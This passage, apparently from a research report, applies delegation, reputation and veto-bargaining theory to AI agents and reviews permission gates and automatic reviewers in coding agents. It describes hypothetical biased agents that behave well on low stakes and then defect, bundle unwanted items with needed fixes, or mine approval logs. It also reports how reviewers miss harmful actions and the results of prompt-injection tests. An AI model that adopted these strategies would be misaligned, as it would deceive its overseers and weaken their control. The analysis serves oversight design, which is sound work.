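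Ettinger and Jehiel attribute this to a simple mistake. Receivers knew that human senders lied half the time overall, and many seem to have assumed that they lied half the time in every round. A receiver who reasons this way starts out 20% confident that the sender is honest and becomes 80% confident after four true messages. But if a quarter of human senders use the tactic, a sender who has sent four true messages is about as likely to be one of them as an honest program.

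A manager could make the same mistake with an AI agent. She may know roughly how often faulty agents misbehave overall, but a low rate on routine work might only mean that they misbehave on other tasks.

### How fast to extend authority

Large jumps in stakes make the agent's record uninformative, but raising its authority in small steps helps less than it appears to, because the agent can look beyond the next step. In the example, 40% of enemies lie on the first decision if the second has twice its weight. If a third decision with four times the first's weight follows, none lie on the first. Although each step only doubles the stakes, an enemy does better by waiting to lie.

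In *Starting small to communicate*, Atakan, Koçkesen and Kubilay (2020) work out how stakes should rise when an informed adviser doesn't know whether the decision-maker is biased. The adviser stops sharing information once the decision-maker has shown a bias. Similarly, a manager might give an agent data and cut off its access if it misuses the data.

A biased decider resists temptation now only if it can gain enough from accurate information later. Under the paper's formula, the decider is exactly indifferent between resisting and giving in when each decision matters 4b² times as much as the one before, where b is the bias. With b = 1 and three decisions, the decisions carry about 5%, 19% and 76% of the total stakes. The biased decider sometimes gives in at each step, so good behaviour gradually becomes more convincing. If the bias is below one half, the pattern reverses and the largest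 decision should come first.

Neither party in this model wants to expose a biased decider immediately, because useful communication would then end. A manager who can replace an AI agent may want to learn sooner whether it is biased, as in the test that Aghion and colleagues describe. If so, she should raise the stakes more slowly than under the formula, so that a biased agent has less reason to wait before acting on its bias.

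Low stakes can also reveal a fault. In *Dynamic signaling with stochastic stakes* (Gryglewicz and Kolb, 2022), good conduct is costly, and a good reputation brings less benefit when stakes are low. Even an uncommitted oil company might keep up its environmental spending while oil prices are high, but it might cut that spending when prices fall. A company that keeps spending at unusually low prices improves its reputation, because an uncommitted one might have stopped. Its reputation depends only on the lowest stakes at which it has continued, so more good conduct at higher stakes doesn't improve it.

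The key factor in both models is whether a badly motivated agent would have been tempted. An agent inclined to skip tedious checks is most tempted on dull tasks that nobody is likely to inspect, so routine work is a good test for that fault, but not for wanting to influence releases.

### When a good agent protects its reputation

Giving an agent more authority based on its past advice can also distort the advice of an unbiased agent. Morris (2001), in *Political Correctness*, drops Sobel's assumption that a friend always tells the truth. A good adviser shares the decision maker's goals but also wants her to believe its advice in future, while a bad adviser always wants a higher action.

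Suppose the bad type always asks for more servers, while the good type asks only when its evidence favours them. The evidence is right 75% of the time, and the manager begins 50% sure that the agent is good. If it asks for more servers and turns out to be right, her confidence still falls to 43%. If it turns out to be wrong, her confidence falls to 20%. If it recommends against more servers, she knows that it is good, whatever happens next. (These figures follow from Morris's formulas when both types report as described.)

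A good agent with evidence that the manager needs more servers therefore has to choose between giving honest advice now and having influence over later decisions. Morris proves that if later decisions matter enough relative to the current one, advice on the current one can't convey any information. A trial period on unimportant decisions comes close to that case. The manager would learn neither how many servers she needs nor which type of agent she has.

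When the distortion is milder, she may still gain from keeping a record, because a bad agent moderates its advice to protect its reputation and she learns something about its type. Morris finds that these benefits can be larger or smaller than the distortion, depending on the stakes.

If the manager delegates the decision, a good agent can also show that it is unbiased by buying so few servers that a biased agent wouldn't imitate it. The manager could then identify the good agent, but would have too little capacity. An agent with a record of suspiciously small purchases may be trying to look unbiased.

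Morris's result depends on the direction of the possible bias. If a bad agent wants the opposite of what the manager wants, as in Sobel's model, honest advice doesn't hurt a good agent's reputation. The distortion arises when the manager suspects a particular bias, such as a preference for more servers, and honest advice sometimes resembles what an agent with that bias would say.

### One fault in two decisions

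A strong correlation makes an agent's record more informative, but it also makes the agent's advice a worse check on its own work. Suppose the agent tests a new version on its own and then advises the manager on the release. Its testing and its recommendation each have a 10% chance of being faulty. The table, calculated for this report, shows how the correlation between the two faults changes the risk.

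| Correlation between faults | Recommendation faulty if testing was sound | Recommendation faulty if testing was faulty | Both faulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% | 1% |
| 0.5 | 5% | 55% | 5.5% |
| 0.9 | 1% | 91% | 9.1% |

If faults in the agent's testing and in its recommendation were unrelated, the recommendation would usually still be sound after bad testing, but at a correlation of 0.9 it would almost always be faulty too. For example, an agent that underestimates how dangerous a bug is will test too little and then recommend the release.

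The manager benefits from the correlation only if she can recognise faulty testing. If she finds that the agent skipped important tests, and the correlation is 0.5, the chance that its recommendation is also faulty rises from 10% to 55%. She should then review its recent advice as well as its tests. If she can't recognise faulty testing, the correlation only makes it more likely that the testing and the recommendation are both faulty.

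A company may let its agent run tests but leave release decisions formally to a manager. If she approves whatever the agent recommends, one fault can affect both decisions, so the restriction may protect the company less than it expects. For an independent check, she needs evidence that doesn't depend on the agent's judgment, such as error rates from a small group of customers or a test that someone else designed.

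### Evidence from language models

Work on language models suggests that a fault in one kind of task can spread to others. In emergent misalignment, fine-tuning a model on a narrow task (training it further on a small set of examples) makes it behave badly on questions well outside that task. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) describes this misbehaviour as broad but uneven. In this report's terms, biases on different tasks are related, but a model that misbehaves on one question may still answer another well.

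The researchers tried different training schedules but found no strong example of one that taught a model the narrow task equally well with less damage elsewhere. They also measured how fine-tuning changed the model's internal activity, and found that the changes on the training prompts overlapped moderately to strongly with those on the evaluation questions. This overlap fits a shared cause but doesn't prove that one fault produced both kinds of behaviour.

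The unevenness was partly predictable. Zhang and colleagues used a model's internal activity on a question before fine-tuning to predict how well aligned its answer would be afterwards. A developer might use such predictions to choose which decisions to examine most closely, instead of assuming an average score applies to all of them.

These results give a manager reason to investigate further when an agent misbehaves on a routine task, but less reason to trust an agent that has behaved well. The experiments begin with training that causes misbehaviour, so they don't show how often an agent with a clean record has a hidden fault, or supply a value of ρ for testing and releases. A model whose training has made it worse at many tasks may also misbehave on routine work, whereas Sobel's strategic enemy deliberately avoids doing so.

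To separate the two, a manager would have to compare how the same agent handles similar decisions with low and high stakes. She could vary the apparent value of a purchase while keeping the evidence about traffic the same, and see whether the recommendation changes more than the stakes justify. Recent models often treat a situation as a possible test, so good behaviour in this comparison is weaker evidence than it seems.

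She can also set limits that don't rely on the record. *Delegation without Priors* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) considers a principal who knows only the largest upward bias the agent could have. For a purchase between 0 and 1 and a bias of at most 0.3, she can let the agent choose freely and lose no more than 0.090 in any state. If the bias could exceed 0.5, her best rule without a lottery is to fix the purchase at 0.5. After a year of good routine decisions, she should loosen these limits only if that year gives her a reason to lower the largest bias she thinks possible on the important decision.

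## Approving or rejecting what the agent proposes

With an approval gate, the manager can refuse the agent's proposal but can't replace it with her own. This also limits the agent without relying on its track record, and it gives her more control than delegation but less than advice. How much a refusal protects her depends on the default, meaning what happens when she refuses.

### What she gets by refusing

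Suppose first that she and the agent both know what she wants. Her ideal server purchase is 0.5, the agent's is 0.9, and the default if she refuses is 0.2. She'll accept any proposal at least as close to 0.5 as the default, so the agent proposes 0.8, the highest she'll accept. This leaves her no better off than if she had refused. If the default were 0.45, the agent could get only 0.55.

| Default | What the agent gets | Manager's loss | Her loss if she refused |
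|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.160 | 0.250 |
| 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.090 | 0.090 |
| 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.0025 | 0.0025 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.040 | 0.040 |

At a default of zero, the agent gets everything it wants, and the gate does no more for her than full delegation.

Romer and Rosenthal (1978) modeled this arrangement in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, with local spending votes in mind. An official who wants the largest possible budget, such as a school superintendent, puts one proposal to the voters, who can only accept or reject it. In one of their examples, a highway department proposes to replace a bridge. The worse the old bridge is, the more spending voters will approve for the new one, even though the best size for a new bridge doesn't depend on the old one's condition.

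Oregon's school districts later provided a test. Before 1987, a district whose voters rejected its budget often fell back to very low spending or none. From 1987 to 1990, such a district kept at least the previous year's dollar spending. Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal find in *The twilight of the setter* that this guaranteed minimum sharply limited districts' ability to win approval for large budgets by threatening a low fallback.

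Romer and Rosenthal also point out that voters can be better off if the official may spend something without asking them. The same is true of a manager who requires approval for every server to be safe. Her rule makes the default zero, and in the example she ends up with 0.9. If she lets the agent renew 0.45 without approval and ask only when it wants more, she ends up with 0.55.

In their model, the law sets the default and the official can't change it, but an AI agent that handles renewals might be able to change it. If the agent waits until the last day of the old contract to make its proposal, refusing will have much worse consequences. The manager should therefore set both the default and a deadline for proposals herself.

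Refusing 0.8 won't get her a better proposal if each side knows what the other wants, according to a result by the political scientist David Primo that Cameron and McCarty (2004) report in *Models of Vetoes and Veto Bargaining*. The agent would propose 0.8 again in the last round, so she gains nothing by waiting for it, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

They also note that refusals should never happen under these conditions, because the agent proposes only what the manager will accept. If she approves everything, her approval rate alone can't show whether she is still holding the agent to 0.55 or has stopped reading the proposals.

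### When only the agent knows the right answer

In the earlier case, the agent knows θ, every θ from 0 to 1 is equally likely, and the agent wants 0.1 more than the manager does. Suppose the default is 0.2 and the agent always proposes its favourite amount. If it proposes 0.35, the manager infers that the need is 0.25. She refuses, because the default is closer to 0.25 than the proposal is. She would refuse any proposal between 0.2 and 0.4 for the same reason.

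The agent therefore changes what it proposes. In one equilibrium, it leaves the default of 0.2 in place when the need is between 0.1 and 0.3, and proposes 0.6 when the need is between 0.3 and 0.5. She accepts 0.6 because the need averages 0.4 when the agent proposes it, which is no closer to the default than to 0.6. For all other needs, the agent proposes its favourite and she accepts.

Her loss is 0.0153. That is half of what she would lose with the best advice (0.0308), but more than the 0.0100 she would lose by giving up the veto. A more favourable equilibrium brings it down to 0.0113. (These figures are worked out here.)

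Dessein finds that keeping a veto typically leaves the principal worse off than full delegation unless the conflict of interest is extreme. In the uniform case, as Mylovanov (2004) restates the condition in *Veto-Based Delegation*, delegation is better if the bias is at most a third of the distance from the default to 1. With a default of 0.2, the limit is 0.27. Above that, the veto is better as long as the principal isn't too risk-averse.

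The veto hurts her because she can't promise not to use it. When the need is 0.25, she would like the agent to propose 0.35, since a loss of 0.01 is better than the result of the exaggeration. But once she sees 0.35, she prefers to reject it.

Dessein takes the default as given, but the comparison changes if the manager can choose it. The published version of Mylovanov's paper (2008) proves that a veto with the right default achieves the best outcome available to the manager. In the uniform case that default is 1 − b, so with a bias b of 0.1, she should announce that the company will buy 0.9 if she refuses a proposal.

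The agent then proposes its favourite amount if that is at most 0.9, and proposes 0.9 if it wants more. She accepts all of these proposals. For example, if the agent proposes 0.6, she infers a need of 0.5, and 0.6 is far better for her than 0.9. She refuses anything above 0.9, so the agent has no reason to propose more. Her loss is 0.0087, the same as with the best cap on a delegated purchase.

This differs from the earlier advice to choose a default close to her own ideal because the agent wants something different. Here its favourite amount depends on the need. When the need is 0.3, it wants 0.4 and would dislike getting 0.9 as much as getting −0.1, so it can't use the default against her. The agent in the first example wants 0.9 whatever the facts are, so a default of 0.9 would give it what it wants. For agents whose wishes don't depend on the facts, Hu and Lei find in *The optimality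 of (stochastic) veto delegation* that some form of veto is still optimal if the principal is more averse than the agent to risk among the options other than the status quo.

In most approval systems, a refusal means that nothing happens. That default is low for an agent biased toward doing more, and the veto could be worth having only if the bias exceeded a third. With a bias of 0.1, her loss is 0.016 in the equilibrium described above. If the agent instead wants to do less than she wants, the scale is reversed and the best default is close to zero. When the agent always wants releases to be 0.1 smaller than she does, a gate with no release as the default reduces her loss from 0.0100 to 0.0093. In this model, the usual kind of gate therefore works better with an overcautious agent than with an overeager one, though companies probably install it for other reasons.

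### What the manager has to commit to

Mylovanov's result requires the manager to give up nearly all her other options. Suppose she could also buy 0.5 after refusing a proposal. With a bias of 0.1, she would do so whenever the agent proposed something between 0.5 and 0.7, and the agent would stop proposing its favourite amounts in that range. Of the amounts the agent would otherwise buy, she can keep only the largest, 0.9, as an option after refusing. An approval screen that also lets her edit the proposal gives her too much freedom for the result to hold.

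In return, she doesn't have to describe every permitted action in advance. Mylovanov quotes US Supreme Court Justice Byron White, who argued in 1983 that without a veto Congress must either write laws for endless special circumstances or hand its lawmaking power to the executive. Similarly, a manager can't list everything an AI agent may do. She still needs to know roughly how biased the agent is. Setting the default a little too high, at 0.95, raises her loss only from 0.0087 to 0.0089, but setting it below 0.9 will tempt her to refuse some proposals she should accept.

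A manager who can't bind herself formally might still build a reputation for accepting proposals. *Relational Delegation* (Alonso and Matouschek, 2004) studies a principal who deals once with each of a series of agents, all of whom know how she treated the earlier ones. She can always overrule an agent, but if she breaks her usual practice, later agents will go back to giving vague advice. The paper finds that when the agents' biases are small, the best practice is almost always to approve every project up to a certain size.

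At a bias of 0.1, she could gain at most 0.01 by trimming one purchase, and would then lose an extra 0.022 on each later one. By this report's own calculation, she therefore keeps to her practice if she values each purchase at 31% or more of the one before. But even if she values each purchase at 90% of the one before, she will break with her practice for one that is more than about 20 times as important as usual.

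An AI agent that starts each task without a record of past approvals can't respond to her reputation. To benefit from it, she would have to give the agent that record or state her practice in its instructions, and the agent would have to take it into account.

### Proposals that are better dropped

The comparison between a veto and delegation changes when some proposals are so bad that the principal would rather have nothing. Marino (2007), in *Delegation versus Veto in Organizational Games of Strategic Communication*, finds that a veto is then better, however far apart the two parties' preferences are, if it makes the agent drop low-quality projects he would otherwise carry out and if such projects are common enough.

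Suppose an agent proposes either a small trial of a new feature or a full release. The agent knows whether the feature is major, minor or faulty, but the manager doesn't. If neither the trial nor the release happens, the agent and the manager both get a payoff of zero.

| Feature | Manager's gain: trial | Manager's gain: full release | Agent's gain: trial | Agent's gain: full release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
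| Major | 1 | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| Minor | 1 | −1 | 2 | 1 |
| Faulty | −2 | −10 | 1 | −1 |

Suppose that out of 100 features, 60 are major, 15 are minor and 25 are faulty. If the agent decides alone, it releases the major ones in full and tries out the rest, and the manager gains 265. If the manager can approve or reject each proposal, she refuses trials, because most of them would be for faulty features. The agent then drops the faulty features, since releasing them in full would harm it as well as the manager. But it proposes full releases for the minor ones, which she approves because she can't tell them from the major ones, and she gains 285 overall.

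Now suppose 25 features are minor and 15 are faulty. She still refuses trials because they would lose her 5 in total, but she now gains 275 with the gate and 295 without it. The gate removes fewer bad features and distorts more good ones than before. She would be better off if she could commit to approving every trial, but she would not keep that commitment.

Dessein's warning about the veto and Marino's defence of it can both be right. Dessein's principal chooses an amount, and a refusal mostly replaces a slightly excessive amount with a worse one. Marino's principal gains by stopping projects altogether. Mylovanov attributes their opposite conclusions to the default that follows a refusal, which neither principal chooses. Requiring approval before an AI agent deletes data is closer to Marino's case, while requiring approval for how many servers it buys is closer to Dessein's.

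### When the agent doesn't know what she will accept

So far we have assumed that the agent knows the manager's preferences. But the manager may know something about them that the agent doesn't, such as how much the company is willing to spend. Kartik, Kleiner and Van Weelden (2020), in *Delegation in Veto Bargaining*, find that a proposer in this position often does better by offering a menu than a single proposal.

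Suppose the agent wants a purchase of 1, the default is zero, and the manager's ideal could be anything from 0 to 1 with equal probability. The agent's best single proposal is 2/3, and she refuses it a third of the time. If it instead lets her pick any amount up to 1, it never gets less than her ideal, and it gets more than 2/3 when she wants more. Both are better off. (The losses in the table are calculated here, with the agent's measured from its own ideal.)

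| What the agent does | Manager's loss | Agent's loss |
|---|---|---|
| Makes the best single proposal | 0.037 | 0.407 |
| Offers any amount from 0 to 1 | 0 | 0.333 |
| Knows her ideal and makes a single proposal | 0.083 | 0.167 |

The proposer can sometimes do better by offering less than the whole range. Removing the middle options pushes some managers to a larger purchase and others to a smaller one. If managers' ideal purchases are more often large than small, and the proposer cares only about the average result, he should offer only his favourite. In intermediate cases, the best menu is often a range with a minimum, such as "at least 0.4".

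The proposer offers a shorter menu when the other side is more likely to agree with him, because he offers choice only to avoid a refusal. In the earlier delegation models, by contrast, an agent who wants what the principal wants gets more freedom.

The last row of the table gives a manager a reason to be careful about what the agent learns. If it knows that her ideal is 0.3, it can propose 0.6 and leave her no better off than if she approved nothing. An AI agent with a log of everything she has approved and refused could estimate her limits quite well. An agent with the same goals as hers would use the log to make better proposals, but a biased one could use it to propose the most she will accept.

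The menu result also assumes that the agent keeps to its offer. If it can withdraw the smaller amounts after she shows interest in them, she has reason to hide that interest.

### Several items in one proposal

When a proposal covers several decisions at once, an agent can get approval for an item that would be rejected on its own. In an example made for this report, the agent proposes both an amount of security work and a purchase of servers. The manager and the agent both want 0.5 of security work, and the default is 0.2. For servers, the manager wants the default of 0.5, and the agent wants 0.9.

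If she votes on each item separately, she approves 0.5 of security work and refuses any increase in servers, so her loss is zero. If the agent puts both into one proposal, it can ask for 0.5 of security work and 0.8 of servers. She loses 0.09 on the servers, but she would lose the same amount on security by rejecting the proposal, so she has no reason to refuse. The agent gets servers she doesn't want by tying them to a security fix they both want.

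How much the agent can get again depends on the default, meaning what happens if its proposal is refused. If refusing would leave 0.45 of the security work in place, the agent could get only 0.55 of servers. An agent can attach more of what it wants to the solution when the shared problem is more urgent.

Refusing the bundle in the hope of getting the security work alone gains her nothing if the agent can always return with the same bundle, even though it wants the security work too. Cameron and McCarty note that most predictions of their simpler models still hold with several dimensions, as long as each side acts as one party. She needs a rule, set in advance, that the agent must submit such items separately.

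She can instead delegate the security work. The agent will then do 0.5 of it without asking, because that is the amount it prefers, and it will have no security proposal to attach the servers to. She loses nothing by delegating, because she and the agent agree about security.

Some bundles are worth allowing. Suppose retiring an old tool is worth 5 to the manager and −1 to the agent, while adopting a new one is worth −2 to the manager and 4 to the agent. The agent would never propose the first change alone, and the manager would reject the second. Bundled, the two changes are worth 3 to each party, a gain they would lose if the manager had to vote on each change separately.

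Reviewers may also need to approve or reject linked decisions together. If an agent proposes to move a database and to change the code that reads it, approving one without the other could break the service. The agent has a reason to exaggerate such links, so someone else should check whether each part could go ahead alone.

When the agent doesn't know her preferences on several decisions, it has to choose a menu of combinations to offer her. Kleiner gives a mathematical condition for testing whether a menu is the best one for the proposer, but not a simple rule that a company could follow.

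A single manager never has to approve a proposal she likes less than the default, but a committee that votes by majority has weaker protection. *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Polity* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2022) studies a proposer who can propose a series of changes, each to whatever the last vote left in place. When there are enough ways to trade one member's interests against another's, as when members divide a budget, the proposer always ends up with its favourite outcome. This holds for any original default, even though the voters look ahead and the proposer can't commit to its later proposals.

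## Approval rules for AI agents and how well they work

The manager in these models reads every proposal before she accepts or refuses it. A coding agent can make hundreds of proposals in a day, so companies that sell agents have to decide which proposals a person should see. Most let the agent take some actions alone, require approval for others and block the rest. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* describes such a rule for the company's own use of its coding agent, Codex. The agent can connect to expected websites, needs approval for unfamiliar ones, and can't connect to ones that OpenAI has ruled out.

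### How Claude Code sorts actions

In manual mode, Claude Code asks for approval before most actions that edit files, run commands or use the network, according to Anthropic's *Permission modes*. Users can change this by writing rules. An allow rule lets the agent run a certain kind of command without asking, an ask rule always makes it ask first, and a deny rule blocks the command in every mode.

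Another way to reduce prompts is a sandbox, which Anthropic's *Sandboxing* describes as boundaries set in advance, within which the agent can run commands more freely. The boundaries limit which files the agent can reach and which servers it can contact, and Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* argues that both limits are needed. In economic terms, the sandbox is a delegation set. Sandboxing cut prompts by 84%, according to an Anthropic figure cited in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026).

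Users can also switch off nearly all prompts and checks. In March 2026, Anthropic introduced a middle option, auto mode, in which a second AI model, rather than the user, reviews actions (*Auto mode for Claude Code*). It became the default on several paid plans from August 14 (*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026). In current versions, it is the default for terminal sessions on every plan, with a few exceptions.

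| Action | Who decides in auto mode |
|---|---|
| Covered by an allow, ask or deny rule | Usually the rule, which may call for a person |
| Reading files, or editing them in the project folder | Usually the agent alone |
| Anything else, such as most commands and web requests | The automatic reviewer |

Edits in the project folder skip the reviewer because programmers keep a history of those files and can check the changes later. The reviewer has a list of actions to block, including mass deletion of cloud storage, changes to live systems, and grants of access to other people's accounts or code. It also has a list of actions to allow, such as installing software that the project already depends on.

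Anthropic divides the blocks into hard and soft. Nothing the user says can lift a hard block, and the built-in hard block covers sending private data outside. A user can lift a soft block by asking for the exact action. For example, asking the agent to force-push a particular branch authorises it to overwrite the shared history of the code on that branch, but asking it to "clean up the repo" does not.

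### What the reviewer reads

The reviewer reads the user's messages, the project's standing instructions and the commands the agent wants to run, but not the agent's explanations or the output of its tools. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the explanations might persuade the reviewer to make a bad decision, and a file or web page might contain hostile instructions. When Anthropic included this material, the reviewer did worse on a test set of actions that went beyond what users had asked for.

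The reviewer let the fewest harmful actions through when the user's messages were also removed, but it then blocked things that users had plainly requested, so Anthropic kept those messages. The reviewer still lacks some useful facts. If a user says "cancel my job" and the agent names a specific job, the reviewer can't tell whether the agent looked the name up or guessed it.

The reviewer first makes a quick yes-or-no judgement on each action, leaning toward blocking. If that judgement is to block, the reviewer reasons at length about the same material before deciding. In the March tests, the quick judgement alone would have blocked 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 6.6% of harmful ones. With the second step, the reviewer blocked 0.4% of harmless actions but missed 17% of harmful ones.

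In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer had identified the danger but treated something the user had said as permission for more than it covered. Anthropic tuned the reviewer mainly for agents that are overeager or make honest mistakes, because it had seen those problems in its own use.

### What follows a refusal

An agent can usually continue its task after the reviewer blocks an action. The reviewer gives a reason, and the agent is instructed to look for a safer method and respect the purpose of the block. This makes false alarms less disruptive than if each one stopped the work until a person returned.

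After three blocked actions in a row or twenty in one session, auto mode pauses and asks the user about further actions. In March, Anthropic ended the run at that point if no one was available to ask. Now the agent skips the blocked action and continues with the rest of the task. Users can also review recent blocks and let the agent retry one.

A user can set a limit in conversation, for example by telling the agent not to release a new version until she has checked it. The reviewer then blocks the release until she lifts the limit herself, even if the agent thinks she would now agree. But the software may drop the message that set the limit when it condenses a long conversation, so Anthropic recommends a deny rule for anything that must never happen.

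### Automatic review at OpenAI and Cursor

OpenAI's reviewer considers only requests to go beyond the sandbox or other set limits. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions from the company's own use, of which 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. The other 720 would all have interrupted someone in manual mode. The reviewer approved 713 of them and refused 7. The agent found a safer way to continue after four of the refusals and stopped to ask the user after the other three.

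OpenAI's reviewer reads more than Anthropic's does. According to *Auto-review*, its input includes the agent's visible updates and tool outputs, but not its hidden reasoning, and it can occasionally look up missing facts. It stops the agent's turn after three refusals in a row, or ten in the last fifty reviews. The user can then approve one retry of a refused action, but the reviewer checks the retry too and may refuse it again.

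Cursor, a code editor with built-in agents, uses a small model to decide whether to block an agent's action, and the model can open the project's files first. In *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, Gomes and McPeak describe its central rule as to be more lenient when little is at stake and more cautious when the stakes are high. The model blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews, and the user is interrupted at least once in about 7% of conversations.

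### Confirmations in consumer agents

Agents for everyday tasks often leave more to the user. Some approval prompts from ChatGPT Actions and the agent Manus give no context for the action the user is asked to allow. Codex needs the user's direct approval to operate another app on the computer, even when automatic review is on.

Developers who build their own agents can let people do more than approve or reject an action. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes a tool from LangChain that lets a person approve, edit or reject each action, and one from Amazon that can return control to the person to change the details. Editing is convenient, but in the theory of vetoes, it gives a biased agent less reason to propose what it actually prefers.

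Yan (2026) compared three kinds of confirmation in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* The 113 participants, all from outside the software industry, supervised a simulated assistant for a day of errands and travel. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions, such as reading bank transactions or buying an airport lounge pass, went beyond what participants had asked for.

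| Arrangement | Average number of prompts | Unrequested actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| The person decides every action | 18.0 | 59.6% |
| A model approves some actions and refers the rest to the person | 10.0 | 53.9% |
| The person writes four rules in advance | 10.9 | 39.6% |

In that group, the model referred all seven unrequested actions to the person, so any that went ahead had the person's approval. Writing rules in advance left most choices open, because participants chose "ask me" for 114 of the 140 rules. They then approved two thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about.

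Approving an unrequested action isn't always a mistake. Nearly everyone let the assistant call the airport to confirm the flight, and some may have welcomed the suggestion. But a company can't rely on approval prompts to keep an agent within its original instructions. The comparison with advance rules is also weaker than the other comparison, because Yan recruited some of the advance-rules group later, without random assignment.

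### Why people approve nearly everything

Anthropic reported in March 2026 that users of Claude Code approved 93% of its prompts, and in August that they approved 97%. These figures don't prove that people have stopped paying attention, though they are often read that way, because an attentive reviewer would also approve nearly everything if nearly everything were safe. If one prompt in a hundred showed a harmful action, a perfect reviewer would approve 99% of prompts, and someone who approved them all without reading would approve 100%. OpenAI's automatic reviewer, which doesn't get tired, approves 99.1% of the requests it gets.

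The rise from 93% to 97% is hard to interpret for the same reason. People may have become less careful, or the agent may have made fewer bad proposals. The users who still saw prompts in August may also have differed from those who saw them in March.

Better evidence comes from how people behave when something is wrong. Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) said they had become less careful over time and sometimes skipped review when rushed. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) collected 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had let actions through automatically, and in 31 the prompt showed a command without showing what it would do to the files (some cases involved both). These reports show ways that review fails, but they can't be used to estimate how often it fails because they leave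 out every case in which it worked.

Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents, compared with 3% of individual prompts. This suggests they read some of what they approve. But people reject plans for many reasons besides danger, so the difference doesn't measure how well they would catch a harmful command.

### What the March error rates would mean

The 0.4% false-alarm rate comes from 10,000 actions by Anthropic's own employees. The 17% miss rate comes from only 52 actions, about nine of which were missed, so its 95% confidence interval is wide, at roughly 9% to 30%. Both figures come from work at one company, and harmful actions may look different elsewhere.

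Suppose an agent takes 100,000 actions and 100 of them are harmful. At the March rates, the reviewer blocks 83 of the harmful actions and misses 17. It also blocks 0.4% of the 99,900 harmless actions, or about 400, so only about one block in six is correct. The table shows how this changes if harmful actions are rarer or more common.

| Harmful actions per 100,000 | Harmful actions blocked | Harmful actions missed | Harmless actions blocked | Share of blocks that are correct |
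|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | 2 | 400 | 2% |
| 100 | 83 | 17 | 400 | 17% |
| 1,000 | 830 | 170 | 396 | 68% |

In the middle row, the reviewer stops most of the harm, and it is worth having as long as a harmful action is more than about five times as bad as a false alarm. But a user who sees five mistaken blocks for every correct one may conclude that the reviewer is useless and turn it off.

The stricter first judgement would block 93 harmful actions in this example, ten more than the full process. It would also block about 8,500 harmless ones, or roughly 780 extra false alarms for each extra harmful action it stops. If each false alarm wastes a minute, the stricter judgement is worthwhile only when a harmful action would waste more than 13 hours of work. Editing the wrong file seldom does that much damage, but the lost course database described earlier took about a day to restore. As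 with the earlier threshold for reviewing a decision, the right strictness depends on the stakes, so a single setting for every command will be too strict for some and too lax for others.

### The comparison with manual review

For its August announcement, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company. The testers knew they were in a coding study, but not which behaviour the researchers were measuring. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to show a clearly dangerous command. Nothing dangerous ran if the tester approved it.

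Testers refused the command 143 times, or 13.6%. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The overlap follows from Anthropic's counts.

| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

Requiring approval from both a person and auto mode would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than auto mode alone. For commands like these, a tired person clicking through prompts stops almost nothing that an automatic reviewer would let through.

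A careful owner would probably catch more than 13.6%. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had nothing to lose from a mistake. They refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after fifty or more prompts, which suggests that fewer prompts would help. Participants in Yan's study blocked about 60% of unrequested actions when they decided on all 18 themselves. They were judging something different, but they had fewer prompts and saw each action described in plain language.

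The 89% may overstate how well the reviewer works, since a clearly dangerous command is easier to judge than one whose danger depends on what the user meant. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested the March version with requests that deliberately left the scope or the risk unclear, and that version missed about four fifths of the actions that went too far. The paper presents this as a stress test, not an estimate of everyday performance. Anthropic's announcement also doesn't report how often the testers or auto mode refused harmless prompts in the study, so it compares them on only one of the two kinds of error.

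Anthropic gives a second comparison from real use. Among sessions that its safety system had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained seriously harmful actions that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence because people chose their own mode and another model graded the sessions. The percentages also depend on how many sessions the system flags. For example, if it flagged 100 of every 10,000 manual sessions and 300 of every 10,000 auto mode sessions, there would be about six harmful manual sessions and seven harmful auto mode ones.

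The companies sell the products they test and choose which results to publish, though Anthropic paid outside firms to run some tests. In one, all 720 attempts to hijack an agent with planted instructions failed against Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against Codex with OpenAI's reviewer. But only 0.09% succeeded against Claude models with no reviewer, so the test is better evidence about the models than about the reviewers. In OpenAI's own test, its reviewer refused 90.3% of invented cases of overeager behaviour. The companies used different cases, so that figure isn't comparable with Anthropic's 83% or 89%.

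### Turning the prompts off

Manual approval also works only if users leave it on. Anthropic reports that 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions start with approval prompts turned off. Nearly half of the active users of the command-line version had written a rule letting some commands run without approval, and many of these rules were very broad.

If harmful actions are equally common in every session, a person who catches every one when prompted, but works without prompts a quarter of the time, will stop 75% of them. The March reviewer would stop 83% if it were always on. A less accurate check can therefore protect better than a perfect one if people leave it on. The reviewer compares less favourably if people turn prompts off mainly where little can go wrong, such as on a computer with nothing valuable on it.

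Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) found that people who had used Claude Code fewer than 50 times approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users.

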